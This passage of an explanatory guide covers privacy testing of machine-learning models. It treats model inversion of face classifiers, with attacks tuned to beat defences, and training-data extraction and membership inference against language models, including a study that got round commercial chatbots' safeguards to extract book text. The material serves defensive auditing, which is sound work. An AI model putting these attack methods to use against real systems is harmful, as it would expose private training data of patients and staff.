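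- R(z) is a penalty for unrealistic pictures, and γ sets how much it counts.

With cross-entropy, a common choice of ℓ, the loss is −log p, where p is the confidence in class c. A random face with 1 per cent confidence has a loss of 4.6, and a face with 99 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.01.

Recent tests mostly use a version called the Plug & Play Attack, or PPA. It generates many random faces and keeps those that the classifier assigns to the target with the highest confidence. It then improves them over 50 steps and selects the images that keep a high confidence after random alterations. This last step removes some images whose high confidence depends on exact pixel values.

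None of the ten attacks that Wen and colleagues tested reconstructed a training set exactly. Against a classifier trained on 20,000 face images, the attack from *The Secret Revealer* produced pictures that poorly matched even their nearest training images, with an average similarity of 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical. Only about a third of the training images were the nearest match for any picture. A report to the hospital should therefore describe a successful result as a likeness of the pharmacist, not a copy of the photograph in the personnel file.

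### Attacks with less access

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate exactly how each number in z affects the loss. An attacker who receives only confidence scores has to estimate this from repeated queries or train another network on the answers. Eight of Wen and colleagues' ten attacks need white-box access, and the other two compensate with data that resembles the private training set.

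Hiding or rounding the scores may not stop an attacker. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding them greatly weakened their attack, but they had not tested whether an attacker could adapt. Later attacks work with no scores at all. The attack in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes small changes around a candidate picture and checks whether the label changes. If some changes turn "pharmacist A" into "nurse B", the candidate lies near the boundary between the two, and the search moves away from it. In several experiments the results came close to those of the best white-box attack. They were also far better than those of an existing black-box attack, even though that attack could see more of the model's output.

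*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) describes a different method. The attacker uses the target's labels to train a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the target, and then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate. This method outperformed the earlier label-only attack by more than 15 per cent on every benchmark. A red team testing a label-only service therefore needs to try both.

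### A risk score for military models

Judging thousands of reconstructions by eye is slow, and people disagree about what they see. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate this assessment for military models still in development. An enemy could capture a deployed model and learn from it what the army had trained it to recognise.

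The pipeline attacks a model, collects the reconstructions for each class and calculates four "losses". The word here means privacy lost, so a high figure is bad:

- Quality loss is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, trained on different data, assigns to the right class.
- Feature loss is the share for which software can guess the class from a written caption, which a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) produces from the reconstruction.
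- Label loss is the share of correct matches when another vision-language model compares the reconstructions directly with a list of possible class names.
- Model stealing loss measures how well an attacker could copy the model. The tester trains the separate classifier further on the reconstructions and measures its accuracy on the target's real training data.

The final score is a weighted sum:

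score = Σₖ ωₖ rₖ, with Σₖ ωₖ = 1

Here rₖ is one of the four losses and ωₖ is its weight. A score below 55 per cent means low risk, 55 to 65 medium, and above 65 high. Shumaker and colleagues gave all four losses equal weight, but a tester can change this. The following invented case shows how much the choice can matter:

| Loss | Result | Equal weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
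| Feature | 80 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Label | 90 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Model stealing | 30 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Score | | 62.5 (medium) | 73 (high) |

The second set of weights would suit an army that cares more about hiding what its model recognises than about stopping somebody from copying the model. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the results, since otherwise a developer could pick whichever set gives the better rating.

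Shumaker and colleagues first tested three common architectures on a public dataset with ten broad classes of animals and vehicles. VGG16 came out as high risk, MobileNetV2 as medium and ResNet50 as low. Using 50 or 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 made no significant difference, so testers could save a lot of computing time by using 10.

The models' ranking depends on the two new measures, feature loss and label loss. With one of the captioning models, VGG16 scored 69.0, MobileNetV2 64.3 and ResNet50 55.9, just inside the medium band. Without feature and label loss, the averages are 55.5 for VGG16, 59.3 for MobileNetV2 and 51.4 for ResNet50, so MobileNetV2 would look the most exposed. The rating also depends on the attack. A different attack, which took about 48 hours in its most thorough configuration, gave VGG16 a score of 60.7, or medium risk.

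A trial on pictures of military vehicles exposed a more serious problem. The model scored only 40.9 at first, and 46.0 after the researchers had adapted the generator and the vision-language models to the vehicle data. Both scores count as low risk. Yet the quality loss was 100 per cent before the adaptation and 97 per cent after it, while the label loss was 26 and 33 per cent. The vision-language model used to calculate the label loss correctly classified only 11 per cent of real vehicle photographs before the adaptation and 36 per cent after it. It would probably have failed to recognise a tank even in a perfect reconstruction, so the low label loss is weak evidence about the target model.

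The pipeline is most useful for comparing models whose classes are broad and easy to name. It would not work well on the hospital's door system, because a caption such as "a woman with dark hair" fits dozens of staff members.

### Attacks adjusted to the defence

Tests on face classifiers usually report attack accuracy, the share (from 0 to 1) of reconstructions that a separate "judge" classifier identifies as the targeted person. Developers of defences have typically measured it by running PPA at its published settings, even when their defence interferes with PPA's search.

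In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (October 2026) tested what happens when the attacker changes those settings. They compared 13 model conditions: one with no defence, nine with methods meant to reduce inversion, and three with ordinary training techniques. They used two datasets of celebrity faces, FaceScrub and CelebA, and two architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. They kept the trained models and the image generator the same throughout.

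One change was to make the steps of the search ten times as large at the start, which can carry it past places where smaller steps get stuck. The other was to replace PPA's loss, either with cross-entropy or with a variant called negative label smoothing. For both of these, the strength of the pull towards the target class depends on

slope = p − q

where p is the current confidence in the target and q is the value the loss aims for. In cross-entropy q is 1, so the pull fades to nothing as p approaches 1. The variant sets q to about 1.05, which p can never reach. Some pull therefore remains even when the classifier is already almost certain, and the picture can keep improving.

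The table gives attack accuracy for some of the ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. The last column shows how a different judge scored the pictures from the standard attack.

| Model | Standard attack | Strongest attack tried | Standard attack, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.823 | 0.969 | 0.463 |
| NegLS | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.069 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.873 | 0.232 |
| TL-DMI | 0.151 | 0.459 | 0.131 |
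| MixUp | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.331 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.430 | 0.632 | 0.901 |
| AT-AT | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

NegLS, which trains a model to be overconfident, looked like one of the best defences, but its measured leakage rose from 0.105 to 0.692 under the adapted attack. Trap-MID plants a decoy signal for each person, in effect a defender's backdoor, to lead the search away from the real face. Its leakage rose from 0.401 to 0.873, higher than that of an undefended model under the standard attack. TL-DMI limits how much of the network learns from the private pictures, and its leakage tripled.

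The gains varied. On CelebA, the result for NegLS rose only from 0.340 to 0.359, and the same changes were less effective overall when Smith and colleagues applied them to another attack. However, the adapted attacks beat the standard one on 25 of the 26 combinations of ResNet-152 model and dataset. The changes were also simple, and a determined attacker could try many more.

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these failures. The attack starts with generated faces of people who are not in the training set. An undefended classifier gives these faces low confidence, so the search has room to improve the score and a clear direction to move in. Models with NegLS and two other defences often give high confidence to faces they have never seen. The search then stops making progress because it reaches a near-perfect score while its picture still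 looks nothing like the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested a defended model by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them to confidences. This makes the model less certain but never changes which name comes first. As the constant increased, attack accuracy rose from below 0.3 to 0.84. An attacker who has the parameters can do the same division, so much of the information that the defence seemed to remove was still there.

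The overconfidence is also dangerous in itself. Suppose the pharmacy's door system uses a confidence threshold that admits 95 per cent of enrolled people. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an undefended model would wrongly accept 19 per cent of strangers at such a threshold, and one with NegLS would accept 98 per cent. With NegLS, the pharmacy would protect its staff's photographs but let in almost any stranger.

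Zhang and colleagues recommend MixUp instead, a standard technique that trains a model on blends of two pictures and their labels. In one of their tests, it cut attack accuracy from 0.86 to 0.11 without making the model overconfident about strangers. But their main comparison used two published attacks, and Smith and colleagues' adapted attack reached 0.906 against a model trained with MixUp. The two teams may have blended the pictures to different degrees, since even the standard attack scored much higher in Smith and colleagues' test. Until somebody runs the adapted attack on Zhang and colleagues' models, MixUp is a doubtful choice for protecting privacy.

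### When the judge is wrong

The judge is usually a classifier trained on the same private pictures and for the same task as the target, so it can share the target's mistakes. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) checked 27 attack set-ups by showing Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the person. In one set-up, attack accuracy was 91% according to the usual judge, but Gemini found a match in only 28% of cases.

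Ho and colleagues then took reconstructions that did not resemble their targets and ran them through the second classifier normally used to judge reconstructions. It still accepted 89 per cent of them as matches, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary photographs of other people. The search had apparently produced patterns that fool both classifiers but mean nothing to a human viewer.

Gemini also makes mistakes. It correctly matched about 94 per cent of pairs of real photographs of the same person and wrongly matched about 4 per cent of pairs of different people. Ho and colleagues report that it agrees well with people's judgments, but a coworker who sees the pharmacist every day might recognise a poor likeness that Gemini rejects.

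Smith and colleagues found errors in both directions. Their second judge had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input and makes it rely more on visible features. For a target model with strong adversarial training, switching to this judge raised the measured attack accuracy from 0.430 to 0.901 on the same pictures. For the undefended model, it lowered it from 0.823 to 0.463. The usual judge recognised 96.9 per cent of real FaceScrub photographs correctly and the second judge 93.3 per cent, so a check on real photographs would not have revealed the problem.

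### What a pass mark means

Suppose the hospital decides that its door system may go live if attack accuracy is below 0.15. A model with NegLS that scored 0.105 would pass. If the testers changed the attack's loss and step size, the same model could score 0.692 and fail. The score depends on both the model and the attack, so a low score may only show that the attack was weak. A pass mark is meaningful only if the hospital also specifies how hard the testers must try.

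A good first check is to run the attack on an undefended model trained on the same photographs. If the attack can't recover faces from that model either, the generator or the settings are probably at fault, and a low score for the defended model isn't evidence that the defense works. The team then needs to vary the attack's settings in combination. The NegLS paper tested cross-entropy and larger steps separately but not together, and so missed the weakness that Smith and colleagues found. The highest score from any attack is the one to compare with the pass mark.

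A high score also needs checking, because the judge may have accepted meaningless pictures. The hospital could use two different kinds of judge, then test a sample of the results in a line-up like the one Fredrikson and colleagues used. Staff who volunteer their photographs would be suitable targets, and the testers should delete the reconstructions afterwards.

An average can hide harm to individuals. If the testers make 50 pictures of each of the 200 staff, an attack accuracy of 0.05 means 500 successful pictures out of 10,000. Those 500 could be spread across all the staff, or they could be all 50 pictures of just ten people. The hospital should therefore also set a limit on attack accuracy for the worst-affected person.

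The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) likewise concludes that no single measure is enough, and recommends reporting how close the reconstructions are, how often the attack succeeds and how well the model still does its job. A door system must also turn strangers away, so a test that measured only accuracy on enrolled staff would have missed the main drawback of NegLS.

### Does privacy cost robustness?

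Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that the defences they studied gain privacy by giving up some adversarial robustness.

According to this argument, a classifier can use visible, stable features, such as the shape of a nose, or faint pixel patterns that help predict a person's identity. People can't see these patterns, and a tiny change to the image can destroy them. A model that relies on them is easy to fool, but an attacker who inverts it recovers little that looks like a face.

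Torp and colleagues tested the common view that inversion works because a model has memorised its training images. They deleted more than 97 per cent of the pixels from every training picture, and the attack still reached an accuracy of 0.592, compared with 0.634 for an ordinary model of similar quality. The generator presumably supplied much of the missing detail. They also trained a model on randomly assigned names, which it could learn only by rote. It memorised 99.6 per cent of them, yet the attack failed. A test for memorisation, such as one with canaries, therefore can't replace an inversion test.

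To measure the trade-off, they recorded each model's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy after the worst possible change to every pixel within a small limit. Across undefended models and three types of defence, these figures accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in leakage (an R² of about 0.95). Cutting leakage by 1 percentage point went with a loss of between 0.31 and 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the pixel changes. The 5.4 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3.

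A correlation could have some other cause, so they also ran an experiment. They trained ten models and randomly assigned half to AT-AT, a method that rewards reliance on the faint patterns. Attack accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.065. AT-AT was also the only method in Smith and colleagues' FaceScrub results for ResNet-152 that the adapted attacks didn't weaken. This is good evidence that giving up robustness can produce privacy, but it doesn't prove that every private model must be fragile.

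The relationship is much looser outside the original group of models. When Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to defences and training methods that had played no part in it, the pseudo-R², a version of the measure for this type of model, was 0.317. They then fitted the formula again to the original kinds of model and tested it on the others:

| How they measured leakage | Pseudo-R² on the other models |
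|---|---|
| Standard attack, usual judge | 0.598 |
| Adapted attacks, usual judge | 0.655 |
| Standard attack, second judge | 0.701 |
| Adapted attacks, second judge | 0.740 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that weak testing had hidden a general rule. The improvement supports their conclusion, but changing the judge helped more than improving the attack. An adversarially trained judge may simply be better at recognizing images extracted from adversarially trained models, which would strengthen the link between robustness and measured leakage. Even the best version predicted leakage with a typical error of about 0.16, so a model with a predicted leakage of 0.30 could easily have a measured leakage of 0.15 or 0.45. A tester can therefore use robustness as a warning sign, but not as a substitute for running the attack.

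The loss of robustness may also matter less in practice than it sounds. Torp and colleagues had to use extremely small pixel changes because nearly all the models in their comparison, including the undefended ones, already failed completely at the size researchers normally use. The largest change in their formula is less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A hospital has little robustness to lose if its door system has no protection against such tampering. It has more to worry about if the system was adversarially trained, because that training seems to make faces easier to recover.

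Robustness can sometimes help privacy. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for services that return only labels. The service adds random noise to many copies of each input and returns the most common label. Small changes to the input then leave the label the same, which removes the signal that the boundary attack of Kahla and colleagues depends on. The attack's success rate fell from 73 to 4 per cent. At a setting that kept the classifier's accuracy at 98.4 per cent, the attack succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Training with differential privacy gave similar protection only when accuracy was reduced to 61.7 per cent.

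This result is consistent with the trade-off because the two concern different attackers. Jin and colleagues hide information from an attacker who sends queries, while Torp and colleagues study one who has the parameters and could run the model without the added noise. Jin and colleagues also found that their method doesn't stop an attacker from training a copy of the model on its answers. The attacker could then try to invert the copy.

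### How realistic is the attacker?

The attacker in these tests, whom Torp and colleagues call idealised, has the model's parameters, a good generator for the right kind of picture and enough computing power for thousands of attempts. The generator is the easiest of the three to get. Smith and colleagues used one trained on public photographs of people who appear in neither of the private datasets.

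The parameters are harder to obtain, but a company may publish them, an employee may leak them, or a thief may take a device that contains them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) adds that an attacker who extracts a copy of a model through queries can use it for inversion. The copy is never exact, so the white-box score may overstate what such an attacker could recover.

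The attacker also needs a reason to invert the model. The standard experiments use celebrities, but anyone who knows a celebrity's name can find a better picture with a search engine. Inversion matters more when the pictures are not public or when membership of the group is secret, as with undercover police officers. If the door system labels its classes "employee 1" to "employee 200" instead of using names, the attacker gets only a face, although that may be enough to identify the person.

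For the hospital, the choice of test depends mainly on where the model runs. If it runs on a locked server that returns only "open" or "stay shut", an outsider can't ask for a particular person's class, and limits on the number of attempts would slow any attack further. The team should still run the white-box test to learn how much harm a leak of the model's parameters could do. If the model runs on a tablet mounted beside the pharmacy door, the white-box score matters much more, because anyone who steals the tablet may also get the parameters.

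## Testing a language model for leaked training data

An attacker who inverts the pharmacy's face classifier gets at best a likeness of a pharmacist. The hospital's letter-writing model returns text, so it could print a former patient's name and diagnosis word for word. The attacker only needs an input that makes the model print the record, and doesn't have to reconstruct anything. A tester has to find out whether such inputs exist and whether the text they produce comes from the training data.

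### What each test proves

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its parameters store it in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces that text in its output. Nobody can extract a passage that the model hasn't memorised, but a model may have memorised passages that no known prompt brings out.

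One formal definition of memorisation, which Wen and colleagues give for classifiers, compares models trained with and without a record:

memorisation = Pr(correct on the record | trained with it) − Pr(correct on the record | trained without it)

If 95 per cent of models trained with an X-ray label it correctly, and 60 per cent of models trained without it also do, the score is the difference, 0.35. The subtraction removes the accuracy that models could reach from other data alone. Every sound test for leaks needs some version of this comparison, because a good language model can complete many sentences it has never seen.

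Membership inference can prove that a record the attacker already has was in the training data, but it gives the attacker no new text. A successful extraction proves that the model trained on a passage and memorised it, and that a user can get it out. If an extraction fails, that proves little, because another prompt might have worked.

### Planting canaries

The hospital planned to plant 20 invented patients in its training letters and discard the model if testers could recover even one. That rule is too weak by itself, because 20 failures in 20 independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of 14 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for failed attacks. The test also misses partial memorisation, where the model has learned something about a patient but not enough to reproduce the record.

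Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a more sensitive measure called exposure. At the hospital, the test would go like this:

1. The testers write a sentence with a blank, such as an invented patient's name followed by a six-digit code.
2. They fill the blank with a random code and keep a record of it.
3. They plant the sentence in the training letters, using different numbers of copies for different canaries, and train the model exactly as they would train the real one.
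4. They calculate how probable the trained model finds the sentence with the planted code, and with every other possible code.
5. They sort the codes from most to least probable and note the rank of the planted one.

The exposure is then

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

With a million possible codes, a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker with access to the model would need. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary's rank could be anywhere in the list, so chance alone would produce an exposure of around 1 bit.

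Testers must plant canary codes in the data before training. A code invented afterwards could not have influenced the model, so its rank would not measure memorisation. A real patient's number can't replace a canary, because real numbers follow patterns that can make them probable even if the model hasn't memorised them. A team that forgets to plant canaries has to retrain the model to run this test.

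Ranking every code is slow when there are billions of them. The tester can instead score a random sample and fit a smooth curve to the scores to estimate how many codes would score better than the canary.

*The Secret Sharer* also describes a test of Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google had trained it on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted random word sequences, called canaries, between one and 10,000 times among billions of other sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries. Even 10,000 copies raised the exposure only to 10, which made the canary about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative but still not nearly likely enough to extract.

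Other models did worse. The researchers trained one language model in two ways that gave almost the same accuracy. When a canary appeared nine times in the training data, one version memorised it well enough for the researchers to extract it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Memorisation also began early in training, well before the model started to overfit, so stopping training sooner didn't prevent it.

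A high exposure doesn't mean a user will see the secret. The planted code can be the most probable of a million whole codes even if the model would normally begin with a different digit. Testers should therefore report both exposure and the number of canaries they recovered.

### Why canary scores vary

The result depends heavily on how testers plant the canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and desired answers. Each answer contained a random four-digit code. With 10,000 possible codes, the highest possible exposure was 13.29. The table gives median results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model they trained to sort bank customers' questions.

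| Change to the test | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the code in the training input instead of showing it | Below 1.2, with 64 copies | 13.29, with 16 copies |
| Add other canaries that have more copies | 3.36, with 4 copies | 13.29, with 4 copies |
| Move the canaries from the first fifth of training to the last, at a constant learning rate | 3.68, with 8 copies | 13.29, with 8 copies |
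| Make the same move with a learning rate that falls during training | 8.76, with 8 copies | 1.32, with 8 copies |

The first row can be explained by copying. The model can produce the right answer by copying the code when the input shows it, so training does little to associate the code with the customer. The model has to memorise the code if the input hides it. The timing results probably reflect the size of the updates. Later examples usually leave a stronger trace, but not if the learning rate is close to zero by then.

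Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low score under one protocol is not enough evidence of a low risk under another. The hospital's model turns a doctor's notes into a letter, and most of the patient's details appear in both. A canary whose details appear in both might get a reassuringly low score. But if doctors sometimes add a diagnosis to the letter that wasn't in the notes, the model may memorise that diagnosis far more readily. The hospital needs some canaries with details in both the notes and the letter, and others with details only in the letter, spread over the whole training run.

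### Membership inference with reference models

The simple loss-threshold attack described earlier makes many mistakes because some records are easy for any model. A letter made of stock phrases will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA:

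1. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that each record is in the training set of half of them.
2. For the record under test, the tester collects each reference model's confidence p in the right answer and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record ("in") and another to those that didn't ("out").
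4. The tester calculates φ for the target model and checks which curve it fits better.

The last step uses the ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose the means are 4 and 1, both variances are 1, and the target model's φ is 3.5. The ratio is then e³, or about 20, so the observed value is 20 times as likely if the model trained on the record.

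The experiments used 256 reference models for most datasets and 64 for the largest. If a small image classifier takes six minutes to train, training 256 takes about 26 hours, and testers can use the same models to test every record. Few testers could afford to pretrain a large language model even twice. Fine-tuning costs much less, so the hospital could reasonably fine-tune several dozen versions on random halves of its 20,000 letters.

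Average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm an attack can do. An attack that identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. The first exposes some people completely, while the second is useless.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of members that the attack identifies) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members). On one image classifier, the simple loss attack was about 60 per cent accurate, mostly because it recognised non-members, and it identified essentially no members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. LiRA was only slightly more accurate, at 63.8 per cent, but it identified 8.4 per cent of members at the same false positive rate.

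### Does membership inference work on large language models?

Most attacks on language models do without reference models because of the cost, and much of their early apparent success came from badly designed tests. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting classifier that identified 94.7 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent without using the language model, by telling old articles from new ones.

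Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training data. They took a version saved partway through training and used text that came before that point in the order as members and text that came after it as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only in whether the model had seen them. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is chance.

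Attacks do somewhat better on a larger benchmark. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters, after matching members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. The attacks that reached it include one of the simplest, which compares the model's loss with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. That attack averaged 0.59 on pretraining data alone, fairly close to the results of Wang and colleagues. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, so the choice of test data can matter more than the choice of attack.

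These attacks might be failing only because they use little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models of up to 1 billion parameters and running LiRA at full strength. The attack clearly beat chance, but under typical training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeated training on the same data raised the AUC considerably, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters. Results on models that saw each text once are therefore little reassurance for a hospital that goes over its letters several times during fine-tuning.

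A record can also be easy to identify as a member and still be nearly impossible to extract. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues calculated that even the easiest of them to extract would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A red team with time for only one of these tests therefore has to decide which harm matters more. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC don't measure memorisation risk at all.

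### What counts as extraction

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that training data can be extracted from OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated a lot of text with the model, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some people's contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way round the training that makes ChatGPT behave like an assistant, and extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200.

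In the usual laboratory test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough that a chance match is very unlikely. Shorter matches are much less reliable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages that it had trained on and comparable ones that it hadn't. When the target was only 10 tokens long, the model completed the unseen passages about 24 per cent as often as the training passages, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were correct guesses.

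They turned this comparison into a formal test. The tester gives each passage a score, the probability that the model will generate it, and does the same for N control passages that the model can't have seen. Then

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the suspect passage, p is 0.001. The test also works when a prompt gives away the answer, because the controls then score just as high and the suspect passage doesn't stand out. For the hospital, letters written after the training data was collected would make good controls, as long as they come from the same wards and follow the same format.

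The comparison can detect memorisation that no attacker could exploit. In the most sensitive case, a 50-token passage from a book could count as memorised by the open model Llama 3.1 70B even if the model's probability of generating it were as low as 10⁻²⁷, too low for anyone to see the passage by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

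Exact matching misses real leaks, such as a patient's letter reproduced with a comma out of place. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives examples of passages that the model would never reproduce exactly but had more than an 80 per cent chance of reproducing with a few small differences.

### How much current models give away

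Estimates of how much training text language models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). A wide range is to be expected, since the figures are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures. Repetition accounts for much of the variation. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), two open models correctly continued a passage in less than 1 per cent of attempts if it appeared once in the training data, and in 45 to 48.5 per cent if it appeared at least ten times. The higher figures come from only 26 passages, but the gap is very large. The hospital should remove duplicate letters before training and take particular care with patients who have many near-identical ones.

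Companies add safeguards to their commercial chatbots to stop them from reproducing training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening of a book and asked for the rest, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best result for the first Harry Potter book.

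| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to get round safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. They chose books they expected models to have memorised, and most of their attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. Newer models have replaced all four. The study is good evidence that memorised text can be extracted despite safeguards, but a discharge letter that appears once in the training data is a very different case from a famous novel with many copies online.

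Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give the attacker more control over how the model picks its words, with no company in between to filter the output or block the user. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce almost all of the same book from a short opening.

Some larger claims are doubtful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models, after further fine-tuning, could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a copyrighted book. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries which could leak phrases from the book. The study also lacked a comparison with books the models hadn't seen. Because of these problems, the figure isn't reliable evidence of memorisation. But Cooper accepts that the study's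 longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine, and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier. Extraction tests on a fine-tuned model should therefore also cover data from its earlier training, if available.

Memorisation can spoil other tests too. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming ability, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

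### Differential privacy and how to audit it

Differential privacy offers something that no test can, a mathematical guarantee. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are 0, the record has no effect. If ε is 2, the record can make an outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

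Developers usually do this by limiting how much any one record can change the parameters in a training step, then adding random noise to the step. In *The Secret Sharer*, this was the only method tested that eliminated memorisation, but it also made the models somewhat less useful.

Differential privacy still lowers the quality of language models considerably. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from the training data, but judged the model about as good as ordinary models from around five years earlier. The guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences gets weaker protection. A hospital would want the guarantee to cover each patient, even one with a dozen letters in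 the training data.

A mistake in the code can invalidate the guarantee without anyone noticing, so testers audit it with planted records. The definition implies a limit on every membership attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, no attack can identify more than 0.74 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If an attack does better, the claimed ε must be wrong. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest ε that fits the attack's results:

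ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

Suppose the hospital invents 1,000 patients, plants a random 500 in the training data and leaves out the rest. Its attack flags 60 of the planted patients (12 per cent) and 5 of the others (1 per cent). Ignoring δ, that suggests an ε of at least ln 12 ≈ 2.5. With only 500 patients in each group, chance could account for some of the gap. Using the low end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the planted patients (about 9.3 per cent) and the high end for the others (about 2.3 per cent), the lower bound falls to about 1.4. The audit would contradict a claim that ε was 1 but not a claim that it was 2.

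An audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, since a better attack might reveal more. The mathematical proof gives an upper bound, if the code does what the proof assumes. A large gap between the two could mean the training is more private than the proof guarantees, or that the attack was weak.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Text can also leak from a system's search index. Many search tools convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and developers sometimes store these lists with less protection than the documents. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. The model produced a draft, then revised it over several rounds by comparing the draft's embedding with the original. It recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

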